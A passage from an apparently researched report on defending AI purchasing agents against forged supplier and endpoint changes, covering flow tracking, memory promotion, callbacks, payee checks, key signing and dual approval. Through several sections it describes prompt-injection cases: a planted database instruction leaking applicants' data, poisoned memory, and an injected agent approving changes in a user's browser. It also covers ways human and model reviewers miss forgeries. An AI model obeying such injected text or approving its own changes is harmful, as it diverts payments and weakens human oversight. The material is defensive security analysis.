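Their own agent, Randori, also labels every value, but its plan can explicitly accept a particular untrusted one. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where the account number came from could not reveal the forgery, because the number came from the file the user wanted the agent to follow. A payee register would have stopped the payment if the attacker's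 account was not in it, but it would also have stopped an honest payment to a new payee.

Flow tracking is also hard to implement correctly. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL can miss a secret when a program reveals it by *not* changing a variable, because the interpreter updates labels only for steps the program takes. A register lookup is much simpler and leaves less room for such mistakes, but it also protects much less.

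Attacks can also succeed when several agents work together, even if each is protected separately. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent queried a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, each with its own CaMeL protection. A hidden instruction in the database still caused the system to email job applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinating agent had copied the database text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The researchers' fix sends outside data separately from instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with the fix.

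The tea company would face this problem if one agent read its mail and another placed its orders. If the first agent wrote in a summary that Calder had moved, the ordering agent would receive this as an internal message. With the register in place, the ordering agent could not use the new address even if it accepted the message as true.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to long-term memory. The agent sees placeholders instead of the text of untrusted entries. A value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or if that exact value has been confirmed for that tool. In tests with four models on the dormant attacks from *Trojan Hippo*, no attacks succeeded when a language model handled confirmation, but up to 10% did when the system accepted every request.

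In PerMIT, a confirmation covers a value and a tool but not a purpose. If the tea company had confirmed another supplier's address for the ordering tool, the agent could send orders meant for Calder to that address without asking again. The register prevents this by tying each address to a supplier and a permitted use.

### Promotion to trusted memory

In May 2026, Zha and Wang, in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, proposed a stricter way to handle what an agent remembers. The agent's notes go into a store of candidates, which the software does not load automatically into later sessions. The software promotes a candidate to trusted memory only if it meets all of these conditions:

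- It fits a fixed format.
- It comes from a permitted source.
- It applies only where the rules allow, for instance to one user or task.
- Its authority does not exceed a set maximum.
- It expires within a set time.

The model can propose an entry but cannot approve one. The format rules reject tool permissions, rules about outside communication and free-form instructions for the future, so they would probably reject a note telling the agent to send Calder's orders to a new address.

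A company could add a format for destinations, and the promotion step would then work much like the register's queue of proposals. But none of the five conditions tests whether an entry is true. A hacker who had taken over Calder's mailbox, as happened to a supplier in Baltimore, could send a correctly formatted address from it, and the software would promote that address if the company had listed the mailbox as a permitted source. To find out whether Calder has moved, someone has to ask Calder through another channel.

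Zha and Wang tested promotion as part of a larger defense on one of the three agent frameworks they had attacked. The defense blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued but give no figures for completed tasks or delays.

*MemLineage* (2026) offers a less restrictive alternative. Its software signs each memory entry to show who wrote it, records which earlier entries it came from, and refuses sensitive actions that depend on untrusted entries. This leaves the agent freer to take notes, but the protection works only if the software correctly identifies which earlier entries influenced a new one. A company that uses a register does not need to trace that influence for addresses, because they never come from the agent's notes.

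### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's fixed plans reduce task completion even without its policies. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, the share completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any results and could not add a step when a result showed that it needed one.

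CaMeL has even more trouble with open-ended work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on shopping, software projects and daily errands, where the next step often depends on what the agent has just found. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model, though no attacks succeeded either. *AutoDojo* also notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, so some of the failure may come from the setup rather than the design. CaMeL is also significantly slower than lighter defenses because it generates long programs, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

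A register should reduce the agent's usefulness less than this, because it only stops the agent from supplying an address itself. The tea company's agent can still read its mail, change its plan halfway through and choose among registered suppliers. But none of these studies tests a register on its own, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The drawbacks would arise mainly when a destination really does change. If Calder moved its ordering system on a Friday evening, orders might fail until someone reviewed the change on Monday. The company would also have to pay for that review and have a person or program maintain each entry.

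### Agents that look for new services

Some agents are useful because they find services that nobody has entered in a register. For example, the tea company might want its agent to look for a cheaper carton maker, which the agent cannot do if it can deal only with suppliers already in the register.

Part of the difficulty is that known services move, and a lasting identifier can help with that. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026) discusses a draft standard that gives each agent a permanent identifier and has a gateway look up its current address. *Beyond DNS* (2025) describes an index that can turn an agent's name into an address and a signed description of what the agent can do. The tea company could then store Calder's identifier, and a genuine move would require no edit to the register. But the company would have to trust whoever ran the index, and it would be exposed if someone else gained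 control of Calder's identifier, as Noma's researchers did with Salesforce's expired domain.

A valid signature shows who signed the description, but a dishonest carton maker can sign one too, so under either system the tea company still has to decide whether to trust a supplier it has never used.

It is better to let the agent add new services with very narrow permissions. Zha and Wang's limits on an entry's authority and lifetime are the closest precedent, although they apply to memory in general. In an invented example, the agent finds a firm called Brook Cartons. The software could create an entry that allows one price request and expires after two weeks. The agent could not use the entry to make payments or to send access keys or customers' addresses. If the price is good, someone at the tea company checks the firm and widens the permissions.

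This lets the agent search, but some risk remains. Even a request for a price discloses how many cartons the company wants. If the agent writes the request itself, injected text could cause it to include something more sensitive, so the software should build the request from a few fixed fields. An attacker could also create many new services and collect a little information through each, which is a reason to limit how many entries the agent can add in a week.

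A false address for Calder might also arrive in a record for a new supplier with a similar name. The Western Australian auditors confirmed 93 duplicate supplier records, most of which existed because a supplier had changed its name or bank details and nobody had deactivated the old record. The tea company's software should therefore send any close match to a person for review, and a new entry should never inherit an existing supplier's permissions.

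Narrow permissions suit a purchasing agent better than a research agent that visits hundreds of websites a day. Nobody could review that many register entries, and an attacker can get the agent to leak private data just by opening a page whose address contains it. A company could let the research agent browse without a register if the agent had no access to private data, keys or payment tools. A separate agent, limited to registered destinations, could then place any orders.

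## Confirming a requested change through a contact already on file

Even with a register in place, someone has to decide which requested changes are genuine. Callback verification means confirming a requested change by contacting the other party through details already on file, never through those given in the request. Calder knows whether it has changed banks, so the tea company asks Calder through an out-of-band channel, which is one separate from the channel the request came through.

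### The callback, step by step

Suppose an email says that Calder has a new bank account. The purchasing agent adds a proposal to the queue, and the finance manager takes over:

1. **Do not reply to the email.** If a criminal sent it, the criminal will answer. The same goes for any phone number or link in it.
2. **Take the number from an older record.** The manager uses the one in the supply contract of March 12. A number that someone added last week could have come from the same criminal.
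3. **Ask for a named person.** This should be somebody the company already knows to be in charge of Calder's accounts, rather than whoever picks up the phone.
4. **Have that person state the details.** The manager asks whether Calder requested a change at all, and then asks for the new account number. If the manager reads the number out instead, a distracted bookkeeper may simply say yes.
5. **Log the call.** The log gives the time, the number dialed and where it came from, who answered, and what they said.

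If Calder's bookkeeper knows nothing about a new account, the manager rejects the proposal and warns Calder that someone may be reading its mail.

The Department of Commerce OIG's *Fraud Alert* (2026) recommends the same approach, after criminals broke into mailboxes and joined existing conversations about US federal grants. It also allows a video call to a known contact. Murphy and Qureshi (2018), in *Controls*, report that since April 2017 staff at their university in Charlotte, North Carolina, have had to contact the supplier through details already in the university's system, not those on the change form.

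### What the ratings are worth

The best available evidence on callbacks is the opinion of finance staff. In its 2026 survey, AFP asked treasury staff which measures against BEC their organizations used and how well each one worked. Four of the eight measures are relevant here.

| Measure | Organizations using it | Rated "very effective" | Rated "effective" | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an authorized contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% | 31% | 6% |
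| Policies for verifying changes to invoices, bank deposits and contact details | 96% | 58% | 33% | 9% |
| Passcodes known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| Training staff to spot fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% | 42% | 16% |

Callbacks got the highest share of "very effective" ratings of all eight measures, but these ratings are opinions and don't measure losses prevented. Because 94% of organizations use callbacks, there are also few organizations without them to compare against. Respondents may have been rating the procedure as written, while most of the failures below happened because staff departed slightly from it.

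A shared passcode is a secret that the two parties agree on in advance and keep out of their emails. The supplier gives the passcode when requesting a change. AFP doesn't explain the lower ratings, but an obvious weakness is that using a passcode reveals it. A criminal could phone Calder, pretend to be the tea company and ask for the passcode, then use it with the real tea company.

### How callbacks fail

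One of AFP's respondents described a callback to the wrong number. A fraudster posing as a client emailed new bank details, and accounts-payable staff called the number in that email to confirm them. The company's system then failed to update the record correctly, so the payment went to the right account. When the fraudster complained, the company sent a wire transfer, which came back because the fraudulent account could not accept wires. No one spoke to the real client until then, and the company avoided a loss because of these two technical faults.

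Ellis (2022), in *Before Portland lost $1.4 million in cyber breach*, reported that the city treasurer of Portland, Oregon, had held up a payment to a housing nonprofit because the name on the receiving account did not match. She wanted to be certain that the housing bureau's finance staff had spoken to someone they knew at the nonprofit. Two officials assured her that the details were correct, and she released the money. The staff had been in touch with the criminal, who had access to a city employee's mailbox and was posing as the nonprofit's treasury manager. The city discovered the fraud a month later, after a second attempt. The treasurer had asked the right question, but she had to rely on somebody else's report that the confirmation had taken place.

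Even a new email to an address on file can reach an attacker who has taken over the account. Mount Royal University's *MRU employee checks for email legitimacy and talks to the hacker* (2019) describes an employee who doubted a message from a colleague. She correctly avoided replying and wrote a new email to the colleague's address in her contact list, but a hacker had taken over the colleague's account and answered her.

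Moriarty (2017) reported in *SOU Hit In $1.9 Million Email Scam* that Southern Oregon University paid about $1.9 million to a false account after an email asked it to change a building contractor's bank details. A spokesman said that the university had followed its process of "review and verification". According to a later report carried by KTVZ, the criminals had used both spoofed emails and phone calls, and the university had recovered $609,000. It was still not known how the university had fallen for the scam, so the case can't show whether a proper callback failed or never took place. The criminals' phone calls may have led an employee to feel that the callback had already been made, even though a call from someone claiming to be the contractor confirms very little.

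Staff sometimes skip the call. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) mentions several incidents in which teams bypassed the callback or accepted confirmation by email, sometimes in the thread that contained the request. The Fresno County Grand Jury concluded that the City of Fresno's existing policies would have prevented the loss if staff had followed them. Some of those policies were unwritten, and employees had learned them through informal training.

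According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news report on the FBI's annual figures, criminals now follow up fraudulent emails with calls in the cloned voice of a chief executive or finance chief. Businesses reported more than $30 million in BEC losses with a confirmed AI component in 2025, about 1% of all reported BEC losses, though victims often can't tell that AI was involved. SecureWorld concludes that even a callback to a known number is no longer reliable.

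That conclusion goes too far. In the calls it describes, the criminal phones the victim, and a cloned voice makes that kind of call much more convincing. When the finance manager dials Calder's old number, a cloned voice isn't enough, because the criminal must also control the phone line to answer. In an example from AFP, a fraudster posed as a company's bank and appeared to call from the bank's real number. The company contacted the bank independently and learned the call was fake. Criminals do sometimes take over phone numbers, and AFP's respondents reported fraudulent texts from known numbers, so staff shouldn't treat the number as proof. They should also stop skipping the other steps because a voice sounds familiar.

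### Changing the contact first

A criminal can defeat the callback by changing the phone number on file first. He asks the tea company to update Calder's number, and because no money is involved, a clerk may well make the change without checking. Some weeks later he sends a second request with a new bank account. The finance manager calls the number on file and reaches the criminal, who confirms the change.

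In a 2019 Baltimore case, a single form changed both a supplier's bank account and its point of contact, according to the Baltimore City Office of the Inspector General's *Investigative Report Synopsis* (2020). Two payments totaling $62,377.50 went to the false account before the supplier complained. A call to the new contact to confirm the new account would have reached the wrong person. Investigators also could not tell at first who had entered the change, because the accounting system's audit function was switched off.

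A company can close this gap by treating a new phone number like a new bank account and confirming it through the previous contact. It should also keep old contacts in the history. If a contact has changed within, say, the last 90 days, the manager should call the older one. Storing contacts separately from destinations also helps, because one form or one stolen login then can't change both.

The first step, changing the contact address, is easier to miss when an agent handles the request. The agent may process dozens of small updates a day, and "please note our new support address" looks less alarming than a message giving a new bank account. The Instagram takeovers through Meta's support assistant relied on such a change.

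### Checking the name on the account

Banks can check whether an account belongs to the person or company the payer has in mind, which is a narrower question than the supplier can answer. In the euro area, the check starts when the payer gives its bank the payee's name and account number, according to Kirchmann's *Verification of Payee*. The payer's bank passes both to the payee's bank, which compares the name with the one on the account. The payer learns whether they match before sending the money.

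Britain's version, Confirmation of Payee, dates from 2019. The Payment Systems Regulator reports more than two million checks a day, covering over 99% of transfers on the Faster Payments network. It calls the service a success in preventing fraud but gives no estimate of the losses avoided, and it has commissioned an independent evaluation of its fraud policies. Losses from invoice and mandate scams, the category closest to supplier bank-detail fraud, fell to a record low in 2025. UK Finance (2026) credits both industry investment in fraud prevention and customer education, so it is not known how much of the fall is due to name checks.

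Banks in the euro area have had to offer the equivalent, Verification of Payee, since October 9, 2025. The EPC (2026), the European banking body that runs the scheme, reports that 2,768 payment providers had joined by April 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, processed 57.4 million checks through its own service in the first five months. In France, Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports a full or partial match for 80% of 180 million transactions in the first month, with little effect on the number of transfers.

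The figures from Luxembourg, published by the bankers' association ABBL, show what a finance department would have to deal with:

| Result | Share of checks |
|---|---|
| Full match | 60% |
| Close match | 19% |
| No match | 14% |
| Verification not possible | 7% |

If one payment in seven returns "no match", almost all of those payments must be legitimate, because fraud is far rarer than that. The name might fail to match because a company uses a trading name or a clerk misspells its legal one. The Euro Banking Association's *A match made in heaven?* (2025) warned before the launch that practical problems with matching could disrupt payments for payers and payees. Staff who see many false alarms may learn to dismiss warnings, just as Portland's officials explained away a real one.

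Still, a name check would catch some crude frauds. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of North Carolina alleges in *Los Angeles Man Indicted For Money Laundering Of $1.9 Million* that Appalachian State University sent a payment meant for Rodgers Builders to an account in the name of Royce Hub Trading. The check would almost certainly have reported a mismatch. The Baltimore Banner reported that, in a Baltimore case, the receiving bank flagged a payment because the names didn't match.

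A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a criminal can register a company with a similar name and open an account for it. The check also doesn't show who asked for the change, so the tea company should use the check alongside the phone call. If Calder's bookkeeper reads out the new number and the bank reports a match with "Calder Packaging", a criminal behind the request would have had to deceive two independent sources.

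No bank can confirm who owns an ordering endpoint. The nearest equivalent to that check is the certificate a web server presents when software connects to it securely. An ordinary certificate shows that the server's operator controls the domain name, but it may not identify the company. The buyer of Salesforce's expired domain could have obtained a valid certificate for it.

### What an agent's software can check instead

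Software can verify a digital signature, which a clerk on the phone can't. The signer keeps a private key, a secret number, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message was signed with the private key and that nobody has altered it since. Unlike a passcode, the private key never has to be sent, so a hacker who reads every message Calder sends learns nothing that would help to sign the next one.

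The tea company has four ways to confirm that Calder's ordering endpoint has moved. None of the agent memory studies covered so far tests them on a change of destination, so this section compares them by how each one works.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open | If a thief has Calder's old key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old key signs the change | Someone holding the old key approved it | Whether that person acts for Calder | The thief can redirect orders and lock Calder out |
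| A signed service description matches the enrolled identity | The holder of that identity published the address | Whether the identity has changed hands | If that key signs the description, the thief can mislead every customer at once |
| An independent registry lists the new address | What the registry contains now | Who entered it, and how | It helps only if changing the entry takes more than the key |
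| A known person at Calder confirms | That person says the change is genuine | Whether they are honest and well informed | It still works, because the call doesn't depend on the key |

In the first check, **key continuity**, the company stores Calder's public key, K₀, at enrolment, when it first sets up the supplier. When Calder wants to replace K₀ with a new public key, K₁, it signs K₁ with the old private key. It later signs K₂ with the private key for K₁, and so on. The company can trust Kₙ only if K₀ really was Calder's and nobody stole any of the earlier keys while the company still accepted it. A key stolen after its replacement can't harm a company that has already switched, but it can harm one whose software was offline and still has the old key on file.

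Someone who steals the current key can sign a single message that changes the stored endpoint to their own and replaces the key with theirs. Calder's genuine messages will then fail the check, including the one that reports the theft.

Calder can take two precautions, but it must arrange both in advance. It can use a separate key for changes and keep that key off the server that handles daily orders, where theft is most likely. It can also register a recovery key, stored offline, that can cancel a change made with the other keys. An attacker who steals the recovery key as well can defeat both precautions.

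**Signed service descriptions.** In the second check, Calder signs and publishes a file that gives its endpoint and describes what the service does. The agent's software can fetch a fresh copy whenever it needs one, so Calder doesn't have to notify each customer.

The software must compare the signer with the identity stored at enrolment, because an attacker can write a false description and sign it validly with their own key. A careless developer could easily check that the signature is valid without checking that it is Calder's. If the company stored only Calder's domain name, a later buyer of the domain would pass the check. A key or a company registration number, linked to the signing key by someone the company trusts, is harder to inherit by accident.

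An independent registry might be a government's list of companies, an industry directory or an index of agents. It is useful to the extent that changing an entry requires something the attacker doesn't have. If a directory resets forgotten passwords by email, for example, an attacker with access to Calder's mailbox can reset the password and change Calder's entry.

The registry's address is also a destination record and needs the same protection as Calder's. Ordinary code should send the query to that fixed address. If the agent instead searches the web for "Calder Packaging ordering address", it may find the attacker's page, much as calling the number in the email could reach the attacker.

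A phone call remains the fallback when a key is lost or stolen. It is slow, and web addresses are awkward to read aloud. A bookkeeper might not notice the difference between orders.calder.example and orders-calder.example, and may know nothing about either. The company should therefore have a technical contact on file for an endpoint, as well as a financial one.

An agent could place the call itself, since language models can now hold a phone conversation. But it should not choose the number or decide whether the answer counts as confirmation. An agent that believed the forged email might take the number from that email, or from a poisoned note. The other person's words also come from outside and could contain an injected instruction. In a safer design, ordinary code dials the number from the register and compares the address the person gives with the proposed one. The agent has no permission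 to mark a change as confirmed, so nobody has to rely on its report that the check was done, as Portland's treasurer had to rely on her colleagues' reports.

Calder might also use an agent to answer such calls. If an attacker has already persuaded that agent that the endpoint has moved, it will confirm the false address. The tea company should insist that a named person confirm any change that isn't supported by a signature.

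### Calder moves its ordering system

Suppose Calder really does move its ordering system, from orders.calder.example to a new host, and emails a signed notice to the tea company. The purchasing agent passes the notice to a small checking program that uses no language model. The program performs these steps:

1. It takes Calder's public key from the register, ignoring any key that came with the email.
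2. It checks the signature on the notice.
3. It confirms that the notice names "calder-orders" and gives the current address correctly. A signature meant for another record therefore can't be reused here.
4. It checks that the notice has the next version number, 3, and has not expired. Otherwise an attacker could resend an old but genuine notice and move orders back to a host that Calder has abandoned.
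5. It connects to the new address and asks the server to sign a random number with Calder's key. This catches a mistyped address, and it shows that the server can use the key.

A notice that passes the check still goes through any approval and waiting period the company requires, but nobody has to phone Calder. If Calder's staff have kept the key safe, checking the notice could take less than a second, even on a Friday evening.

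If a hacker in Calder's mailbox sends a false notice, it fails at the second step because the hacker doesn't have the private key. The hacker's best move is then to write that Calder has lost its key in a server failure and needs the tea company to accept a new one. Companies do lose keys this way, so the tea company needs a procedure for replacing them that is at least as strict as the callback for a bank account. If a support clerk can replace a key because of an email alone, the signature adds no protection.

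The same notice format could work for the bank account, with an account number in place of an address. But a small carton maker may never have used a signing key, and the phone call and the bank's name check are probably enough for a monthly payment. The endpoint is used more often and might move outside office hours, so a key is worth the extra work there.

### When nothing is on file yet

All these checks compare a request with an earlier record, which a new supplier doesn't have. Fresno was partly in this position. It had been paying the contractor by paper check, so it had no bank account to compare, but it already knew the contractor and could have called. One of the city's policies specifically covered established suppliers who asked to switch to electronic payment. The Grand Jury's report also defines a "prenote", a zero-dollar test of an account's number and type. A prenote helps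 catch typing errors, but a criminal's working account will pass the test.

Software often uses a shortcut called trust on first use, in which it accepts and stores the first key a service presents, then warns if the key later changes. SSH, a standard tool for logging in to remote computers, commonly works this way. The shortcut is sound if the first contact was genuine, but if an attacker supplied the first key, the software will store that key and later warn about the real service's key.

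The tea company can do better by getting the first key through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control. Calder can print the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from the key, in the supply contract. The purchasing manager can also call Calder on a number from an official company register or an earlier meeting, and ask its technical contact to read out the fingerprint. Before the first payment, the manager makes the same call to confirm the bank account and runs a name check on it.

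Enrolment is also the time to collect everything that a later change will require, including named contacts for financial and technical matters, the key for changes and the recovery key. Once someone has stolen a key or a mailbox, the company can no longer be sure who is supplying these contacts and keys.

If the agent found the supplier itself, as with Brook Cartons, there may be no contract or earlier meeting, so a person should complete the enrolment before anyone widens the temporary entry's permissions. Even then, confirming the bank details by phone will not expose a dishonest firm, because the firm can truthfully say the account is its own.

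## Requiring a second approval before a change takes effect

A callback protects the tea company only if somebody makes the call and reports it accurately, which didn't happen in Portland. Dual approval requires that when one party enters a change, a different party approve it before it takes effect. If the finance manager phones Calder and enters its new bank account, the purchasing manager has to review the evidence and approve the account before the agent can pay into it.

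Requiring a second approval protects against a dishonest employee, who would need an accomplice, but insiders are rarely the source of payments fraud. Among the organizations in AFP's survey that experienced payments fraud in 2025, 3% named a malicious insider as a source and 70% named business email compromise (BEC) or another fraudulent email. In a BEC case, both approvers may be honest but deceived by the same email.

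### How SAP blocks a changed supplier

Many finance departments keep their vendor master file in software from the German company SAP. A company can mark certain fields in a supplier's record as sensitive, such as the bank account number. SAPinsider walks through what happens when somebody edits one:

1. A clerk changes the supplier's bank account and saves the record.
2. A message tells the clerk that the supplier is now blocked from the payment run, the batch job that pays invoices as they fall due.
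3. Another authorized person opens a separate screen and reviews the change.
4. If that person confirms it, the software lifts the block.

According to SAP, the person who made a change can never confirm it. The software enforces this, so it doesn't depend on staff remembering a policy. In *Vendor payment controls*, the credit union Georgia's Own suggests that such system-based controls may be stronger than manual review alone. The difference is larger for an agent, because a rule in its prompt, like the one in ElizaOS, doesn't stop the payment tool from paying.

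SAP's software stores the new account number immediately, so only the block keeps money from going there. SAP says the block covers the automatic payment run but not manual payments, and that staff can still create purchase orders for the supplier. A clerk settling an urgent invoice could therefore manually send money to an account that nobody has confirmed. An agent with a tool for single payments might do the same, depending on how its developer connected the tool.

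The approver may also be unable to see the change. SAP's *FK08/FD08/FK09/FD09 and IBAN as sensitive field* describes a fault involving the IBAN, the international form of an account number. If the IBAN is the only field marked as sensitive and somebody changes it through one particular screen, the confirmation screen sometimes can't display the change. The approver then has nothing to check, even though no attacker is involved.

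The tea company's queue of proposals avoids the first problem, as long as the agent's tools cannot read an address from a pending entry. The old address stays active until the change is approved, so orders continue. If the old address looks unsafe, any employee should be able to suspend it without a second approval, because a mistaken suspension delays some cartons but can't redirect an order to an attacker.

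SAP also allows further edits to a supplier that is already blocked. The register needs a rule that any edit to a pending entry cancels the approvals it has received. Otherwise, somebody could get a harmless address approved and then replace it, as an attacker could with tool-server entries in Cursor.

### How finance staff rate senior sign-off

AFP's survey has no question about dual approval of supplier changes. The closest measure it covers is a requirement that senior management sign off on transactions over a certain amount. Of the organizations surveyed, 94% have this requirement. Fifty-two percent rated it "very effective", 32% "effective", and 15% lower. Callbacks are just as common, but 63% rated them "very effective".

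AFP doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that a senior manager has little reason to check the account number when the invoice is genuine, as it was in Ocala. A threshold also misses many changes. Criminals could collect several payments that each fall below it, and a change to an ordering endpoint has no amount. The tea company should require the second approval whenever a destination changes, however small the next payment or order will be.

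### When both approvers read the same email

The value of a second approver depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them misses 20% of forged requests. The chance that both miss one is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the two approvers' errors are independent, the second still misses 20% of the bad changes that the first misses, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If both rely on the same false evidence, the second could miss close to 100% of the bad changes that the first misses. Together they would then miss nearly 20%, so the second approval would add almost no protection.

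Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 forged requests are good enough to deceive anyone who reads only the email. Each approver also misses 50 of the other 850, for a total of 200, and their errors on those 850 are independent.

| Number of approvers | Forgeries that pass, independent errors | Forgeries that pass, 150 deceive everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 200 |
| Two | 40 | 153 |
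| Three | 8 | 150 |

These invented figures illustrate why adding approvers often helps little. In the right-hand column, the third approver stops only three more forgeries. If the second approver instead had the result of a call to Calder's old number, many of the 150 would fail, because Calder's answer wouldn't depend on how convincing the email was.

If the agent forwards every change request it reads, it misses 100% of forgeries. The agent and one person together then miss 1.0 × 0.2 = 20%, the same share the person would miss alone, even though two parties have handled the change. The tea company should therefore treat the agent's proposal as part of the request and still require two approvals from parties other than the agent.

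### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although several executives had to approve the transaction. Bybit kept much of its ether, a cryptocurrency, in a "cold wallet", which is designed to stay offline except when funds move. Bybit (2025) announced on February 21 that an attacker had taken control of this wallet during a routine transfer to an online one. Bybit said the attack had "masked the signing interface". The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

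Transfers from the wallet needed signatures from chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a republished New York Times story. Zhou approved what looked like an ordinary transfer. Half an hour later, his chief financial officer called to say that all the ether was gone.

The signers used a web page supplied by an outside company, Safe. The hackers had compromised the computer of a Safe developer, as the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) confirmed, and they used that access to change the page's code. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the altered code did when one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer:

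1. It saved a copy of the genuine transfer.
2. It replaced the details with those of a different transaction and sent that to the signer's wallet for signature.
3. It put the genuine details back and attached the signature for the false transaction, so that the next signer would also see the genuine transfer.

The false transaction changed a destination record. Bybit's wallet was a small program on the blockchain, and it contained the address of a second program that held the wallet's rules. The transaction replaced that address with that of the attackers' program. The attackers could then move the funds without further signatures.

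All three approvals relied on the same falsified page. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the forensic firm Sygnia found the altered code in all three signers' browsers. The attackers had planted it two days before the theft and removed it two minutes after. A fourth or fifth signer using the same page would probably have signed too.

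The wallet the signers used could also show them the transaction separately, but Rivas and colleagues don't know exactly what it displayed. If it showed the details at all, they were mostly long strings of characters, and the most important clue was a field that contained a 1 instead of a 0. Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field in January, so even an expert might have approved it. The researchers conclude that the executives signed without carefully checking the contents, and that companies should expect people to sign this way.

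In a statement six days after the theft, Bybit (2025) said that outside investigators had found no sign of a compromise in its own infrastructure. That is compatible with what Rivas and colleagues found, and it makes the case more worrying for other companies, because the attackers didn't have to break into Bybit to obtain its approvals.

An approver from another organization may not solve this. WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $230 million in July 2024 although its wallet required four signatures, three from WazirX and one from Liminal, its wallet provider. MSMT, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, reports that investigators found no evidence of tampering on the three WazirX devices. Security researchers suspect that the attackers altered the request before the WazirX signers approved it, though they haven't established how.

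Bybit later had security experts supervise the whole authorization process, according to *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (Bybit, 2025). This should help if the experts read the transaction with their own software, because an expert watching Zhou's screen on February 21 would have seen a routine transfer. A mistaken approval is also hard to reverse. By August 2026, Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million, and other exchanges and custodians had frozen about $30.5 million more, together about 5% of the loss (Bybit, 2026).

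### A person as the second approver

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Resilient Cyber quoted an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

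A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of the prompts were for safe commands, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. A better test is how often people refuse commands that they should refuse. Hyrax, a software site, reports that in such a test by Anthropic, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts.

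A second approver who misses 86% of forgeries would add very little. If the first check misses 20%, about 17% of forgeries pass both, even if the two checks' errors are independent.

The purchasing manager at the tea company should do better than a programmer, who may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon, because the manager may see only two or three changes of address a month. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, and infers that they read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. The 39% suggests that people don't approve everything the agent shows them, but it isn't a rate of errors caught, since users may also reject a plan just because they want something else.

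The company can protect this advantage by letting routine orders through without approval. If the manager has to approve every carton order, a change of endpoint will be one request among hundreds and easy to approve without checking. Requests with simple errors, such as a malformed address, can go back to the sender before the manager sees them.

The tea company could also test its approvers by occasionally submitting a forged change, which the software would discard if somebody approved it. With only a few real changes a month, even one test a quarter would give the manager a reason to expect a forged one. In AFP's survey, 84% of organizations retrain or reprimand employees who repeatedly fail simulated phishing tests or open phishing emails, though only 36% rated this "very effective".

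Requiring a person's approval also gives no protection if the agent can approve the change itself. Some agents operate a web browser where the user is logged in. If such an agent ran in the purchasing manager's browser, an injected instruction could make it open the approval page and approve the change, and the log would show the manager's name. The approval should therefore require something the agent can't reach, such as a physical security key or an app on a separate phone.

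### Another model as the second approver

A model can review a change at any hour. In the test Hyrax describes, an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic says that auto mode, which lets Claude Code work without asking the user about each step, matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. These are the developer's results for its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss.

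The 89% figure is unlikely to apply to forged changes of address. A command that deletes a company's files looks dangerous to anyone who understands it, but a forged address such as `orders-calder.example` looks no more dangerous than the real `orders.calder.example`. A forged notice of a new endpoint also doesn't have to contain a command, and prompt-injection detectors often miss text without one.

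Two models may also make the same mistake. A second copy of the agent's own model, given the same email, is the worst choice, because whatever made the first copy accept the email is likely to work again. A model from another developer might be better, but the attacks in *When Agents Remember Too Much* nearly always got into memory, even though the agents ran on four different models. Still, it is easier to get a claim stored than to get a change approved, and those results don't measure how often two reviewing models would make the same mistake.

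Changing what the second model reads is probably more useful than changing the model. It could receive the pending entry, Calder's history in the register and the record of the callback, but not the email or the agent's summary. An attacker would then have little text it could use to influence the model.

In a team of agents, each member may also leave a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose between the two requirements.

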